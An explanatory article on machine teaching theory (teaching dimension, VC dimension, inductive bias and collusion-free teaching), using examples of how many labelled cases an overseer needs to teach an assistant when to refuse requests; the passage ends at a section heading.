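# How many labelled examples does a human overseer need to pin down a desired behaviour?

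## What does it mean to pin down a behaviour with labelled examples?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer system learns how to behave from examples labelled with the right answer. To build a spam filter, for example, people label thousands of messages as spam or not spam, and a training procedure finds a way of sorting messages that agrees with those labels and also works on new mail. The overseer (learning theorists say "teacher") is the person who decides what the system should do and supplies the labels. The learner is the training procedure together with the model it trains. The overseer wants the right behaviour on inputs that nobody has labelled.

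Learning theorists have long asked how many labelled examples it takes to pin down a behaviour. The question also matters in practice, because labels are expensive. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Yinglun Zhu (2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million pictures that took 48,940 paid workers in 167 countries more than two years to label.

The question also comes up for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first pretrain such a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how passages from a huge body of text continue. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of answers to imitate, or of pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Much of what an overseer wants from a chatbot, such as refusing dangerous requests, depends on fine-tuning.

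### Rules, consistency and bias

Suppose that every request to an assistant has a risk score, a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and that the assistant should refuse all requests at or above a certain cut-off. The learner does not know the cut-off. The score is the input, "refuse" or "answer" is the label, and a labelled example is a score together with its label. A rule assigns a label to each of the 1,000 scores. The rule class is the set of all rules that the learner could end up with. Here it has 1,001 members, one for each cut-off from 1 to 1,001, where a cut-off of 1,001 means never refusing.

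A rule is consistent with a set of examples if it gives every example the right label. Suppose the overseer labels score 300 "answer" and score 700 "refuse". The cut-offs from 301 to 700 are consistent with both labels, so 400 rules remain and 601 are ruled out.

Two labels can do this only because the learner considers only cut-offs. If it could learn any assignment of labels to the 1,000 scores, there would be 2^1000 possible rules, and each new label would eliminate half of those remaining. After 999 labels, two rules would be left, one that refuses the last score and one that answers it, and the examples would give no reason to prefer either. At every earlier stage too, exactly half of the rules consistent with the labels would refuse any given unlabelled score. When the inputs are written requests instead of scores, the overseer can't come close to labelling them all.

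So something besides the examples has to determine which rule the learner chooses. This is called inductive bias, and a 1995 survey by Gordon and Desjardins quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples themselves. The survey distinguishes representational bias, which limits the rules the learner can express (for example, to cut-offs only), from procedural bias, which affects how it searches among those rules (for example, by always settling on the highest cut-off that fits). A large neural network can express an enormous range of rules, so the bias that matters for language models is mostly procedural.

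### Finding the cut-off with 300 labels, with 10 and with 2

In passive learning the examples arrive at random. Suppose that every score is equally likely and that the learner sets its cut-off at the lowest score it has seen labelled "refuse" (or at 1,001 if it has seen none). This learner can err only by answering requests that it should refuse. Its error, the share of inputs it labels wrongly, reaches 1% only if its cut-off is at least ten scores too high, which happens only if no example fell on the ten scores that begin at the true cut-off.

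One random example misses those ten scores with probability 0.99, and *m* examples all miss them with probability 0.99^*m*. An overseer who wants 95% confidence therefore needs

0.99^*m* ≤ 0.05, or *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which makes 299 labels, or about 300. A learner that might err on either side of the cut-off has two stretches of ten scores to worry about. The chance of trouble is then at most 2 × 0.99^*m*, and it takes 368 labels to get that below 5%. In either case the number grows roughly in proportion to one over the error. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, work through the same problem on a continuous scale and arrive at something on the order of 1,000 labels for an error of 0.001.

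Active learning lets the learner choose which inputs the overseer labels. Here it can sensibly choose the middle of the range still open, starting with score 500. In the worst case, the number of possible cut-offs then falls from 1,001 to 501, 251, 126, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so ten labels are enough to find the cut-off exactly. Six are enough for an error below 1%, because they leave at most 16 candidates, and a learner that picks the middle of those is off by at most eight scores.

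Halving does not always work this well. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives cases in which choosing the questions saves almost no labels. To adapt one of them, suppose the assistant should refuse a single narrow band of ten scores and answer everything else. The band could be in any of 100 separate places, and an "answer" label rules out only one of them.

In teaching, someone who already knows the rule chooses the examples. If the cut-off is 437, the teacher labels 436 "answer" and 437 "refuse", which rules out every other cut-off. Two labels would be enough even if the scores ran to a million. Xiaojin Zhu's *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* compares the three arrangements in a figure, where passive learning "waits", active learning "explores" and teaching "guides".

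Zhu and colleagues argue that teaching by example is useful because people often know a rule without being able to convey it directly. A teacher who knows the number 437 could just type it in, but a geologist who can sort rocks cannot put the dividing lines straight into a student's head, and somebody who recognises the right passage in any web document may be unable to write the program that would extract it. The overseer of a language model is usually in the geologist's position. She is worse placed than the teacher who knows the number, because a person who can only judge cases one at a time does not know in advance that 436 and 437 are the scores to show. She could still find them by running the halving search on her own judgement, which would take about ten verdicts instead of two.

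### Teaching sets, teaching dimension and VC dimension

The scores 436 and 437 with their labels form a teaching set for the cut-off 437, meaning a set of labelled examples with which only the target rule is consistent. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, built a measure of whole rule classes on this idea. Take the smallest teaching set for each rule, and then take the size of the largest of these:

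TD(*C*) = max over rules *c* in *C* of (min |*T*| over teaching sets *T* for *c*).

This is called the teaching dimension, and for the cut-off rules it is 2. The two extreme rules need only one label each ("refuse" at score 1, or "answer" at score 1,000), but the teaching dimension is the number of labels needed for the hardest rule in the class.

A teaching set in this sense has to work for every consistent learner, including one that picks among the remaining rules in the most unhelpful way. Goldman and Kearns wanted to prevent collusion, where teacher and learner agree beforehand that showing the score 437, whatever its label, means the cut-off is 437, so that one example is nearly always enough. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, remark that a human teacher may be unable to make such an agreement anyway, because the machine represents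 rules differently from a person. They also show that learners that expect helpful examples can learn from fewer of them without any such agreement.

For random examples, the relevant measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that a rule class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs can label a single score, such as 500, either way. They cannot label two scores, such as 400 and 600, in all four ways, because no cut-off refuses the lower score and answers the higher one. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. The number of random examples a learner needs for a given error and confidence depends on the VC dimension. However, the VC dimension is a poor guide to how many examples a teacher needs. The class containing "never refuse" and every rule that refuses exactly one score also has VC dimension 1, but its teaching dimension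 is 1,000.

More than one group developed the idea of a teaching set independently. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called a class teachable by examples if every consistent learner can be led to the right rule with a number of examples that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the inputs. They called a teaching set a "key" and proved that finding the smallest key is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in general. Their journal version appeared in 1991, the same year Goldman and Kearns presented an early version of their own work. Goldman and Kearns published the full version in 1995 and credit Shinohara and Miyano with independently discovering the framework and a few of the results.

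Zhu later widened the subject under the name machine teaching. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines this as the search for the best training set, given a learning algorithm and a target. The learner can be any algorithm and may strongly favour some rules over others. The teacher weighs how far the learner ends up from the target against the effort of producing the examples, and the teaching dimension is a special case. But the teacher has to know how the learner will respond to any training set. Zhu called this a strong assumption in 2013, when the learners were simple statistical models.

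### The exact rule, a low average error, or no serious error

An overseer may want to pin down a behaviour in any of these senses, and some require many more labelled examples than others.

Goldman and Kearns require the examples to identify the exact rule, so that every input gets the right label. For the cut-off, this takes two labels from a teacher or ten from a halving search. Random sampling takes far more, because the sample must include both 436 and 437. For a 95% chance of that, the overseer needs about 3,700 random labels, more than three times the number of possible scores.

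Even then the learner may misapply the rule. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) distinguish teaching a learner to name the right rule from teaching it to apply the rule. They also drop the usual assumption that a learner can always tell whether a rule fits an example. In one experiment they gave GPT-5-nano, a small language model set to minimal reasoning, a number divisible by exactly one of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and asked which one it was. One number is logically enough to determine the answer. When they used numbers on which the model rarely made mistakes in separate divisibility checks, it named the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time. With other numbers it was often wrong more than half the time, and sometimes every time. Stronger models make almost no mistakes on this task, so the size of the effect is specific to a weak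 model, but the gap between what examples imply and what a learner infers from them is general.

The usual goal in the theory of random examples is a low average error. The standard term is "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the 95% in the calculation above and "approximately" to the 1%. The average weights inputs by how often they occur, which is harmless as long as all scores are equally common. But suppose the true cut-off is 900 and only one request in 1,000 scores that high. The rule "never refuse" then has an average error of 0.1%, a tenth of what the overseer allowed, yet it lets every dangerous request through. An overseer who labels 300 requests from ordinary use has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing none that should be refused.

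For safety, the goal is more often to avoid serious errors on every input, however rare. The overseer names the mistakes that must never happen, such as answering a request that scores 900 or more, and tolerates other mistakes. This is a weaker goal than learning the exact rule, since a wrong label at 450 may not matter. The number of labels needed depends almost entirely on the rule class. If the learner considers only cut-offs, one label is enough, because "refuse" at 900 commits it to refusing everything above. If the learner could adopt any assignment of labels, the overseer has to label all 101 scores from 900 to 1,000.

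## How many examples are needed if the learner has no preference among rules?

In the classical theory of teaching, the learner starts with every rule in its class and crosses off any rule that a labelled example contradicts. It has no preference among the remaining rules, so the overseer must supply examples until only one rule is left. No real training procedure works this way, but the theory gives the exact number of examples this learner needs, which varies enormously from one kind of rule to another.

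### Each rival rule needs an example against it

Write *c* for the intended rule and *C* for the rule class. A set *T* of examples, labelled as *c* would label them, is a teaching set for *c* if

for every other rule *c′* in *C* there is an example (*x*, *c*(*x*)) in *T* with *c′*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*).

For the examples to pin down a rule, every rival rule must get at least one of them wrong. Mathematicians have studied the same question for Latin squares, which are grids where every number occurs once in each row and column. Hatami and Qian (2016), in *Teaching dimension, VC dimension and critical sets for Latin squares*, trace it to the statistician John Nelder, who in 1977 looked at how few entries determine the whole grid.

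The overseer faces a covering problem. Each labelled input rules out some set of rivals, and she wants the fewest inputs that together rule out every rival. In the earlier example, where the cut-off is 437, two inputs rule out all 1,000 rivals. Score 436, labelled "answer", rules out the 436 cut-offs from 1 to 436. Score 437, labelled "refuse", rules out the 564 cut-offs from 438 to 1,001.

Goldman and Kearns proved that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. An overseer can use a greedy strategy, always labelling the input that eliminates the most remaining rival rules. With 1,000 rivals, a theorem of Vašek Chvátal's guarantees that she will use at most about 7.5 times the minimum number of examples.

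The overseer never needs more examples than there are rival rules, because one example is enough to rule out each rival. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2017) uses essential inputs to give a lower limit. An input is essential if some rival differs from the intended rule only on that input. Every teaching set must include all the essential inputs, because no other example can rule out the rival that differs only there. If the intended cut-off is 437, scores 436 and 437 are both essential, because a cut-off of 436 differs from it only at score 436, and a cut-off of 438 only at score 437.

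### Numbers for some standard classes

When the learner can adopt any labelling of 1,000 inputs, every input is essential, so the overseer has to label them all.

Conjunctions need far fewer examples. Suppose 20 yes/no features describe each request, and the assistant should refuse when three conditions hold together: the request asks for a procedure, it concerns a pathogen, and it does not come from a supervised laboratory. A conjunction can require a "yes" on a feature, require a "no" or ignore the feature, so the class has 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. Five examples are enough to identify the right one. The overseer first shows two requests labelled "refuse" that meet all three conditions and have opposite values on the other 17 features. These show that the rule ignores those 17 features, and which value it could require on each of the remaining three. The overseer then shows three requests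 labelled "answer", each failing exactly one condition, which establishes that the rule requires all three.

No smaller set would work. With only one "refuse" example, the learner could still believe that some irrelevant feature must have the value it had there. Each condition also has a competing rule that omits only that condition, and ruling it out takes an example that fails that condition and no other. Goldman and Kearns showed that, in general, a conjunction of *r* conditions on *n* features takes min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1) examples. With 20 features, the maximum is 21.

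A linear threshold rule gives each feature a weight and refuses when the total exceeds a threshold. According to Lozin and colleagues, every such rule on *n* features needs at least *n* + 1 examples, and Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1995 that "nested" rules need exactly *n* + 1. A nested rule deals with its features one at a time, for example "refuse if the request mentions a weapon, or if it mentions a pathogen and the user is anonymous". That rule has three features and needs four examples: a weapon alone (refuse), a pathogen with an anonymous user (refuse), a pathogen alone (answer) and an anonymous user alone (answer). Anthony and colleagues conjectured that nested rules are the only linear threshold rules that need just *n* + 1 examples, but Lozin and colleagues found other such rules for every *n* from 4 up.

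Other threshold rules need many more examples. Consider "refuse if at least three of five warning signs are present". All ten inputs with exactly three signs and all ten with exactly two are essential, because a slight change in the weights can flip the label of any one of them without changing any other label. The rule therefore needs 20 of the 32 possible examples, whereas a nested rule on five features needs six. The overseer also can't choose which 20 to use, because every linear threshold rule has exactly one smallest teaching set, as Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992) proved in *On Exact Specification by Examples*.

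The threshold rules that need the most examples are the ones that give every input the same label. With suitable weights, a threshold rule can refuse any one combination of features and no other, so pinning down "never refuse" requires a labelled example of every combination. With 20 features, that is 2^20, or 1,048,576 examples.

| Rule class | VC dimension | Examples for the easiest rule | Examples for the hardest rule (teaching dimension) |
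|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on 1,000 scores | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conjunctions of 20 features | 20 | 2 | 21 |
| Linear thresholds on 20 features | 21 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| All labellings of 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Single-exception class on 1,000 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

### Why "never do it" takes 1,000 examples

The single-exception class contains the rule "never do it" and, for each possible input, the rule "do it only on this input". For example, if "it" is giving out a customer's home address and an assistant can receive 1,000 different requests, the class has 1,001 rules.

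One example is enough to teach an exception. If the assistant should give out the address only in reply to request 612, the overseer labels that request "do it", which rules out "never" and the 999 other exceptions.

Suppose that the assistant should never give out the address. Each "don't" label rules out only the rule whose exception is that request, so after 999 labels two rules are left, "never" and the rule whose exception is the one unlabelled request. Letting the learner choose the questions doesn't help, since Goldman and Kearns point out that a learner can never identify every rule in a class with fewer questions than the teaching dimension. If requests arrive at random, it takes about 7,500 of them on average for all 1,000 to come up.

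The VC dimension is still 1, because no rule in the class does it on two inputs. Any two rules in the class disagree on at most two of the 1,000 requests. If all requests are equally common, a learner that picks any rule from the class without seeing a label is wrong on at most 0.2% of them. An overseer who accepts an average error of 1% therefore needs no examples, while one who wants the exact rule needs 1,000.

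The VC dimension can also exceed the number of examples a teacher needs, though not by as much. Goldman and Kearns built a class in which each rule has one input that it alone labels "yes", and all the rules share a few other inputs, whose labels give the rule's number in binary. With 1,024 rules there are ten shared inputs, and the rules label them in every possible way, so the VC dimension is 10. A teacher needs only one example, the rule's own input. The VC dimension of a finite class is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, so 10 against 1 is the widest gap possible in this direction with 1,024 rules.

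Prohibitions take many examples to teach because a "don't" label on one input does not rule out an exception on another. A single "do it" label is enough to identify the rule here only because the learner knows there is at most one exception. If the class allows up to two exceptions, a rule with two takes two examples, but a rule with one takes all 1,000, because the overseer has to show that there isn't another.

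Adding or removing a single rule can greatly change the teaching dimension. Without "never", the single-exception class has a teaching dimension of 1. A conjunction that sets a condition on all 20 features applies to just one input, so the class of conjunctions already contains every single-exception rule. Adding "never refuse" to that class raises its teaching dimension from 21 to 1,048,576. Zilles and colleagues give this figure, 2 to the power of the number of features, as the teaching dimension of conjunctions.

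In *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, Lee, Servedio and Wan recommend averaging the number of examples needed over all the rules in a class, instead of using the number for the hardest rule. For the single-exception class, the average is just under two. But this average is little help to an overseer who wants "never", the one rule that needs 1,000 examples.

### What if a model can represent any rare exception?

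Adding rules to a class never reduces the number of examples needed to teach a given rule, because the examples must still rule out all the original alternatives. So if a model can represent "never, except on this one input" for each of *N* inputs, a learner with no preference among rules needs at least *N* labels to learn "never", whatever else the model can represent. With 100 yes/no features, *N* is about 10^30.

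Even a simple model can have this problem. A linear threshold rule, which is roughly what a single artificial neuron computes, can isolate any one combination of features. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the teaching dimension is exponential even for fairly short formulas built from yes/no features with "and" and "or". A large language model can presumably represent a huge number of rules of the form "refuse, unless the request contains this particular string", so if it had no preference among rules, no feasible number of labelled examples would pin down a prohibition.

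One objection is that every trained model prefers some rules to others. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, object that the classical results cover only learners that keep all consistent rules, whereas modern learners pick one by optimisation. A learner that assumed "never" until it saw an exception would need hardly any labels. The figure of 1,000 is a worst case over all the ways a learner might choose among the rules that fit.

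This reply is right, but it changes what the overseer is relying on. Suppose she has labelled 300 of the 1,000 requests "don't" and feels confident that the assistant will never give out an address. Her labels rule out exceptions only for those 300 requests, so any confidence she has about the other 700 comes from her beliefs about the learner's inductive bias.

### Exact learning and low average error

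György, Lattimore and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that the difference between exact rules and low average error matters for AI systems in general. Their main concern is deductive reasoning, where a single wrong step can ruin the conclusion. Developers train models to have a low average error on some distribution of problems. György and colleagues want them to aim instead for exact learning, which the paper shows is equivalent to requiring a low average error under every possible distribution of inputs.

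One of their examples uses two rules from the single-exception class. Each input is a string of *d* binary digits, and the rules are "always 0" and "1 on the all-zero string, otherwise 0". With random examples, a learner cannot reliably tell the two apart until it has seen on the order of 2^*d* examples. If no example falls on an input where two rules disagree, the learner sees the same data whichever rule is right, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. György and colleagues turn this into a general bound. If two rules disagree on a random input with probability *p*, every learner given fewer than 1/(2*p*) random examples has at least a 25% chance of failing on one of the two rules. For a pair that disagrees on one request in 1,000, that threshold is 500 examples.

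The bound also applies to learners with preferences. A learner that favours "never" will be right if the overseer wants "never" and wrong if she wants the exception, and the reverse is true of a learner that favours the exception. A bias therefore helps her only if it favours the rule she wants.

Some learners cannot favour one particular rule over another. György and colleagues consider a network that compares two binary numbers of equal length and has to learn either "the left number is at least as large" or "the left number is larger". About half the answers are "yes" under both rules. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which for 16-digit numbers happens on average once in 65,536 random pairs. Swapping the two numbers and exchanging the labels "yes" and "no" turns one rule into the other. Before training, a standard network treats all its input positions alike and both labels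 alike, so it favours neither rule. By the same bound, it has at least a 25% chance of failing if it sees fewer than 32,768 random pairs.

The paper fairly presents the objection to its own position, which is that bigger models and more benchmarks might remove all the mistakes that matter in practice without anyone aiming for exactness. The failures at elementary reasoning that it cites come from 2025 and earlier, and are a poor guide to current models. The paper answers that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once systems have enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. That seems right for prohibitions with clear cases. It is less convincing for the many requests about which sensible overseers would disagree, because there may be no exact rule to learn.

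In one of the paper's experiments, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned to work out, step by step in writing, whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. It got essentially all problems right when they were generated the same way as its training problems, and 99.9% right when they were generated another way. These results are excellent by the usual standard but still not exact.

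György and colleagues discuss choosing the training examples instead of sampling them at random. They prove that at most 2*d* + 2 well-chosen examples can teach any linear threshold rule on *d* binary digits to a learner that always places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. For comparing two 16-digit binary numbers, that is at most 66 examples, whereas random sampling needs tens of thousands. But the examples have to suit both the rule and the learner. They expect that a multi-layer network would do very badly with the same 66, and that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute.

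## How does a learner's inductive bias change the number?

In the single-exception class, an assistant can receive 1,000 different requests for a customer's home address, and a learner with no preference among rules needs all 1,000 labels to learn "never". A learner that prefers rules with fewer exceptions starts with "never" and keeps that rule until a "do it" label contradicts it, so an overseer who wants "never" needs no examples. If she wants an exception for request 612, one example is still enough. A learner with the opposite preference assumes an exception wherever the labels allow one, so she has to label all 1,000 requests before it settles on "never". The rule class and the labels are the same for both learners, so the difference between 0 and 1,000 examples comes entirely from their biases.

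A preference for fewer exceptions also helps in much larger classes. Suppose the learner can label the requests in any of the 2^1000 possible ways. With no preference, every rule takes 1,000 examples. A learner that prefers fewer exceptions needs one example per exception, so "never" takes none, a rule with three exceptions takes three, and "always do it" takes all 1,000.

### Learners that rank the rules

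Gao and colleagues proposed a general model of such learners in 2017, under the name preference-based teaching. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, restate it. The learner ranks the rules in its class and adopts the highest-ranked rule that is consistent with the examples. Write *c* ≻ *c′* if the learner prefers *c* to *c′*. A set *T* of correctly labelled examples teaches the rule *c* if

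*c* ≻ *c′* for every other rule *c′* in *C* that is consistent with *T*.

In the classical theory, the examples must contradict every rival to the target rule *c*. In preference-based teaching, they only need to contradict the rivals that the learner does not rank below *c*. The ranking may contain ties but no cycles. It never increases the number of examples a rule needs, because a set that contradicts every rival works for any consistent learner. The preference-based teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples its hardest rule needs under the ranking that makes that number smallest. For the single-exception class, it is 1.

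The ranking is given in this model, but recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, derives it from the class itself. The procedure first removes the rules with the smallest classical teaching sets and records the set for each. The remaining rules form a smaller class, where each has fewer rivals and may need fewer examples. The procedure repeats on that class until no rules are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest set used. A rule removed early needs examples that distinguish it from every rule still in the class, so the learner ranks the last rules highest. In the single-exception class, the 1,000 rules with an exception are removed first, with one example each, which leaves "never" as the only rule, so it needs no examples.

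A learner that prefers some rules to others can need far fewer examples. With 20 features and no preference, the earlier rule that refuses a request when three conditions hold together took five examples, two labelled "refuse" and three labelled "answer". Recursive teaching sets aside the rules with the fewest conditions first, so the learner prefers rules with more conditions. After the two "refuse" examples, eight rules are consistent, one for each way of keeping or dropping the three conditions. The learner adopts the one that keeps all three, so it needs only those two examples.

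Two examples are enough to teach any conjunction, regardless of the number of features. The rule "never refuse" raised the classical teaching dimension of this class from 21 to 1,048,576, but here it is ranked first, so it needs no examples.

This ranking favours the rules that refuse least because of the class of rules being ranked. If the rules instead have the form "refuse unless all these conditions hold", the same procedure puts the rules that refuse most at the top.

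Zilles and colleagues attribute the ranking to cooperation. A helpful overseer who wanted an exception would have shown it, so a learner that sees a single "don't" label can reasonably conclude "never". The overseer and learner do not need to agree on a list of rules in advance, because each can work out the ranking independently. But this requires knowing the whole class and the teaching sets within it, which nobody can compute for a large neural network. The network's overseer has to accept whatever ranking training produces, and may be wrong about what that ranking is.

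### Six rules and three kinds of learner

For a finite class, no ranking does better than the recursive procedure, but a learner whose preferences do not form a ranking can. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a class of six rules on six inputs. In the table below, 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", and the last three columns list the inputs that the teacher has to label.

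| Rule | Labels on inputs 1 to 6 | No preference | Rule C ranked first | Non-clashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 1, 6 | 1, 6 | 1 |
| B | 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 3, 4, 5 | none | 3 |
| D | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4 |
| E | 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 5 |
| F | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 6 |

Without a preference, C is the hardest rule to teach. It differs from D only on input 4 and from E only on input 5, so teaching it takes both of those inputs and a third to rule out A and B. The recursive procedure sets aside the other five rules, using two examples for each, which leaves C alone at the top of the ranking. The largest teaching set therefore falls from three examples to two.

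Another ranking would not reduce the number of examples to one. The examples for whichever rule is ranked last must contradict all five others, and every rule in this class needs at least two examples to do that.

In the last column, one "yes" label is enough for each rule. After a "yes" on input 1, rules A, C, D and E are still consistent with the label, and the learner chooses A. After a "yes" on input 4, it chooses D over F. After a "yes" on input 6, it chooses F over A and B. So it prefers A to D, D to F and F to A, which no single ranking can produce. Its preference depends on which other rules are still consistent. This looks like a private code between teacher and learner, so it matters exactly which codes the theory forbids.

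### Collusion

Suppose the teacher and learner of the single-exception class agree that a single "don't" label means the exception is the request just before the labelled one. The teacher labels request 613 "don't", and the learner concludes that the exception is request 612. The label is correct, but it fits 998 other possible exceptions equally well.

In 1996 Goldman and Mathias proposed a condition that excludes such codes, and most later models of teaching adopt it. The teacher's examples must be correctly labelled, and a learner that identifies a rule from them must still identify that rule after anyone adds more correctly labelled examples. The code above fails this condition. If someone adds the correct label "don't" for request 41, the learner has the codes for both 612 and 40. Either exception fits both labels, so the learner has no way to choose between them.

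The condition is weaker than it may seem, because it still allows the earlier agreement that showing score 437 means the cut-off is 437, provided the label is "refuse". The learner can get the same result by always choosing the highest cut-off consistent with the labels, and further correct labels then never change its choice. This guarantee is useful to an overseer because she can add correct examples without undoing what she has already taught.

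Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the smallest number of examples that the condition allows, called the non-clashing teaching dimension. Two rules clash if each is consistent with the other's teaching set, and a teacher is non-clashing if no two rules in the class clash. The dimension is the size of the largest teaching set under the non-clashing teacher that makes this size smallest.

No collusion-free model can do better, because none can allow two rules to clash. If two rules clashed and the learner received both teaching sets at once, both rules would fit all the examples. The collusion-free condition would then require the learner to adopt both, which is impossible. If no rules clash, the learner can look for a rule that fits all the examples it has and whose whole teaching set is among them. At most one rule can meet both conditions, so adding correct examples cannot mislead the learner.

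The last column of the table passes this test. For example, A and F both give "yes" on input 6, but F gives "no" on input 1, so they do not clash. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give a more natural-looking case, with four inputs in a circle and four rules that each label two neighbouring inputs "yes". One example is enough if the teacher always shows the first of the two, going clockwise, but it takes two without that convention.

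The gap between non-clashing and recursive teaching can be much wider. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) builds classes from tournaments in which every pair of players meets once. Each player has one rule, which labels that player and everyone they beat "yes". To teach a rule, the teacher shows its player, labelled "yes". Two rules could clash only if each player had beaten the other, so one example is always enough. Simon then decides the matches by coin flips. With a million players, the argument shows that some tournaments give a class in which every rule needs at least eight examples under classical teaching. Recursive teaching therefore also needs at least eight for the rule at the bottom of any ranking.

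Finding a good convention may be computationally hard. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that a closely related problem is NP-hard: deciding whether a single "yes" example per rule can be enough without clashes. The corresponding question for recursive teaching can be answered in linear time.

### How teaching relates to VC dimension

As the single-exception class shows, a small VC dimension puts no limit on the classical teaching dimension. With a suitable ranking there is a limit. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, proved that a finite class with VC dimension *d* has a recursive teaching dimension of at most

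39.3752*d*² − 3.6330*d*.

For a VC dimension of 10, the upper bound on the recursive teaching dimension is about 3,900 examples, however many inputs there are. This bound is probably far too high. When the VC dimension is 1, the recursive teaching dimension is also 1, and in the worst class found by 2017 it was only five-thirds of the VC dimension.

Manfred Warmuth found the smallest class whose recursive teaching dimension is larger than its VC dimension. It has five inputs arranged in a circle and ten rules, which are the labellings 11000 and 11010 and all their rotations. No three inputs take all eight possible labellings, so the VC dimension is 2. But whichever two inputs the teacher labels, at least two rules remain consistent, so every rule takes three examples to teach and the recursive teaching dimension is 3. Non-clashing teaching needs only two examples, according to Mansouri and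 colleagues.

Nobody knows whether the non-clashing dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) describes the question as open and settles one special case. In that case, the rules come from networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each rule labels one point and its direct neighbours "yes". Two examples are enough to teach each rule, or four if the teacher may show only "yes" examples.

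*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) offers a general proof, but the proof has a gap. It proceeds in rounds, as recursive teaching does, and assumes that in every round some set of *d* labelled inputs fits only one remaining rule, where *d* is the VC dimension. If that were true, the recursive teaching dimension could also never exceed the VC dimension. The assumption fails in the first round for Warmuth's class, because any two labelled inputs that fit one rule also fit another.

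Mansouri and colleagues obtain a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension in a different setting. Their learner takes examples one at a time, and the teacher sees its current guess before choosing the next example. The learner's preferences may depend on that guess and on the rules still consistent with the examples so far. For every finite class, some preferences of this kind achieve the proportional number.

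*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of how far one can shrink a labelled sample and still recover all its labels. It proves that on the order of *d*² log² *d* examples and a few extra bits are always enough. An AI system at Google found the proof.

### Learners with a prior

A ranking determines which rule wins but not by how much. Simon and Telle (2024), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, study learners that use probabilities instead. The learner has a prior *P*(*c*) for each rule and a likelihood *P*(*S* | *c*), which is the probability of seeing the examples *S* if *c* is the right rule. It adopts the rule with the largest value of

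*P*(*c*) × *P*(*S* | *c*).

If all rules consistent with the examples make them equally likely, the prior alone determines which rule the learner favours, as a ranking of the rules would. Otherwise, the likelihood adds a second bias from the learner's expectations about which examples an overseer would choose.

Suppose that a learner gives all 1,001 rules in the single-exception class the same prior. It expects an overseer who wants an exception to show that request 90% of the time and one of the other 999, chosen at random, the remaining 10%. It expects an overseer who wants "never" to pick any request at random, since there is no exception to show. The learner now sees one request labelled "don't". The probability of this example is 1 in 1,000 under "never" and 0.1/999, or about 1 in 10,000, under each exception that is still possible. The learner therefore adopts "never" after one label.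 This is a numerical example of the inference that Zilles and colleagues recommended.

A learner with equal priors cannot identify a rule without labels, because all the rules are tied. But Simon and Telle prove that, with the best choice of likelihoods, such a learner needs at most one more example for the hardest rule than a learner whose priors can also be chosen freely.

Such learners can violate the Goldman–Mathias condition. Suppose a learner is undecided between "refuse questions about weapons" and "refuse questions about weapons or poisons", with equal priors. It expects a question about guns with probability 0.6 under the narrow rule and 0.4 under the broad one. It expects a question about poisoned arrows with probability 0.1 under the narrow rule and 0.4 under the broad one. After seeing the gun question labelled "refuse", it adopts the narrow rule, which has the higher likelihood.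 The overseer, who wants the narrow rule, then adds the question about poisoned arrows for variety, also labelled "refuse". Multiplying the probabilities of the two questions gives 0.06 for the narrow rule and 0.16 for the broad one, so the learner switches to the broad rule, even though both labels are correct under the narrow one.

Simon and Telle argue that this is not collusion as long as the probabilities reflect facts about the world. That is reasonable, because people draw the same kind of inference from an odd choice of example. However, their model allows any probabilities, including ones that amount to a private code, and they acknowledge that ruling this out would require further restrictions. Their results are best read as lower limits on what any prior could achieve. With this bias, the overseer also loses the guarantee that more correct examples can do no harm.

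### Learners that prefer short programs

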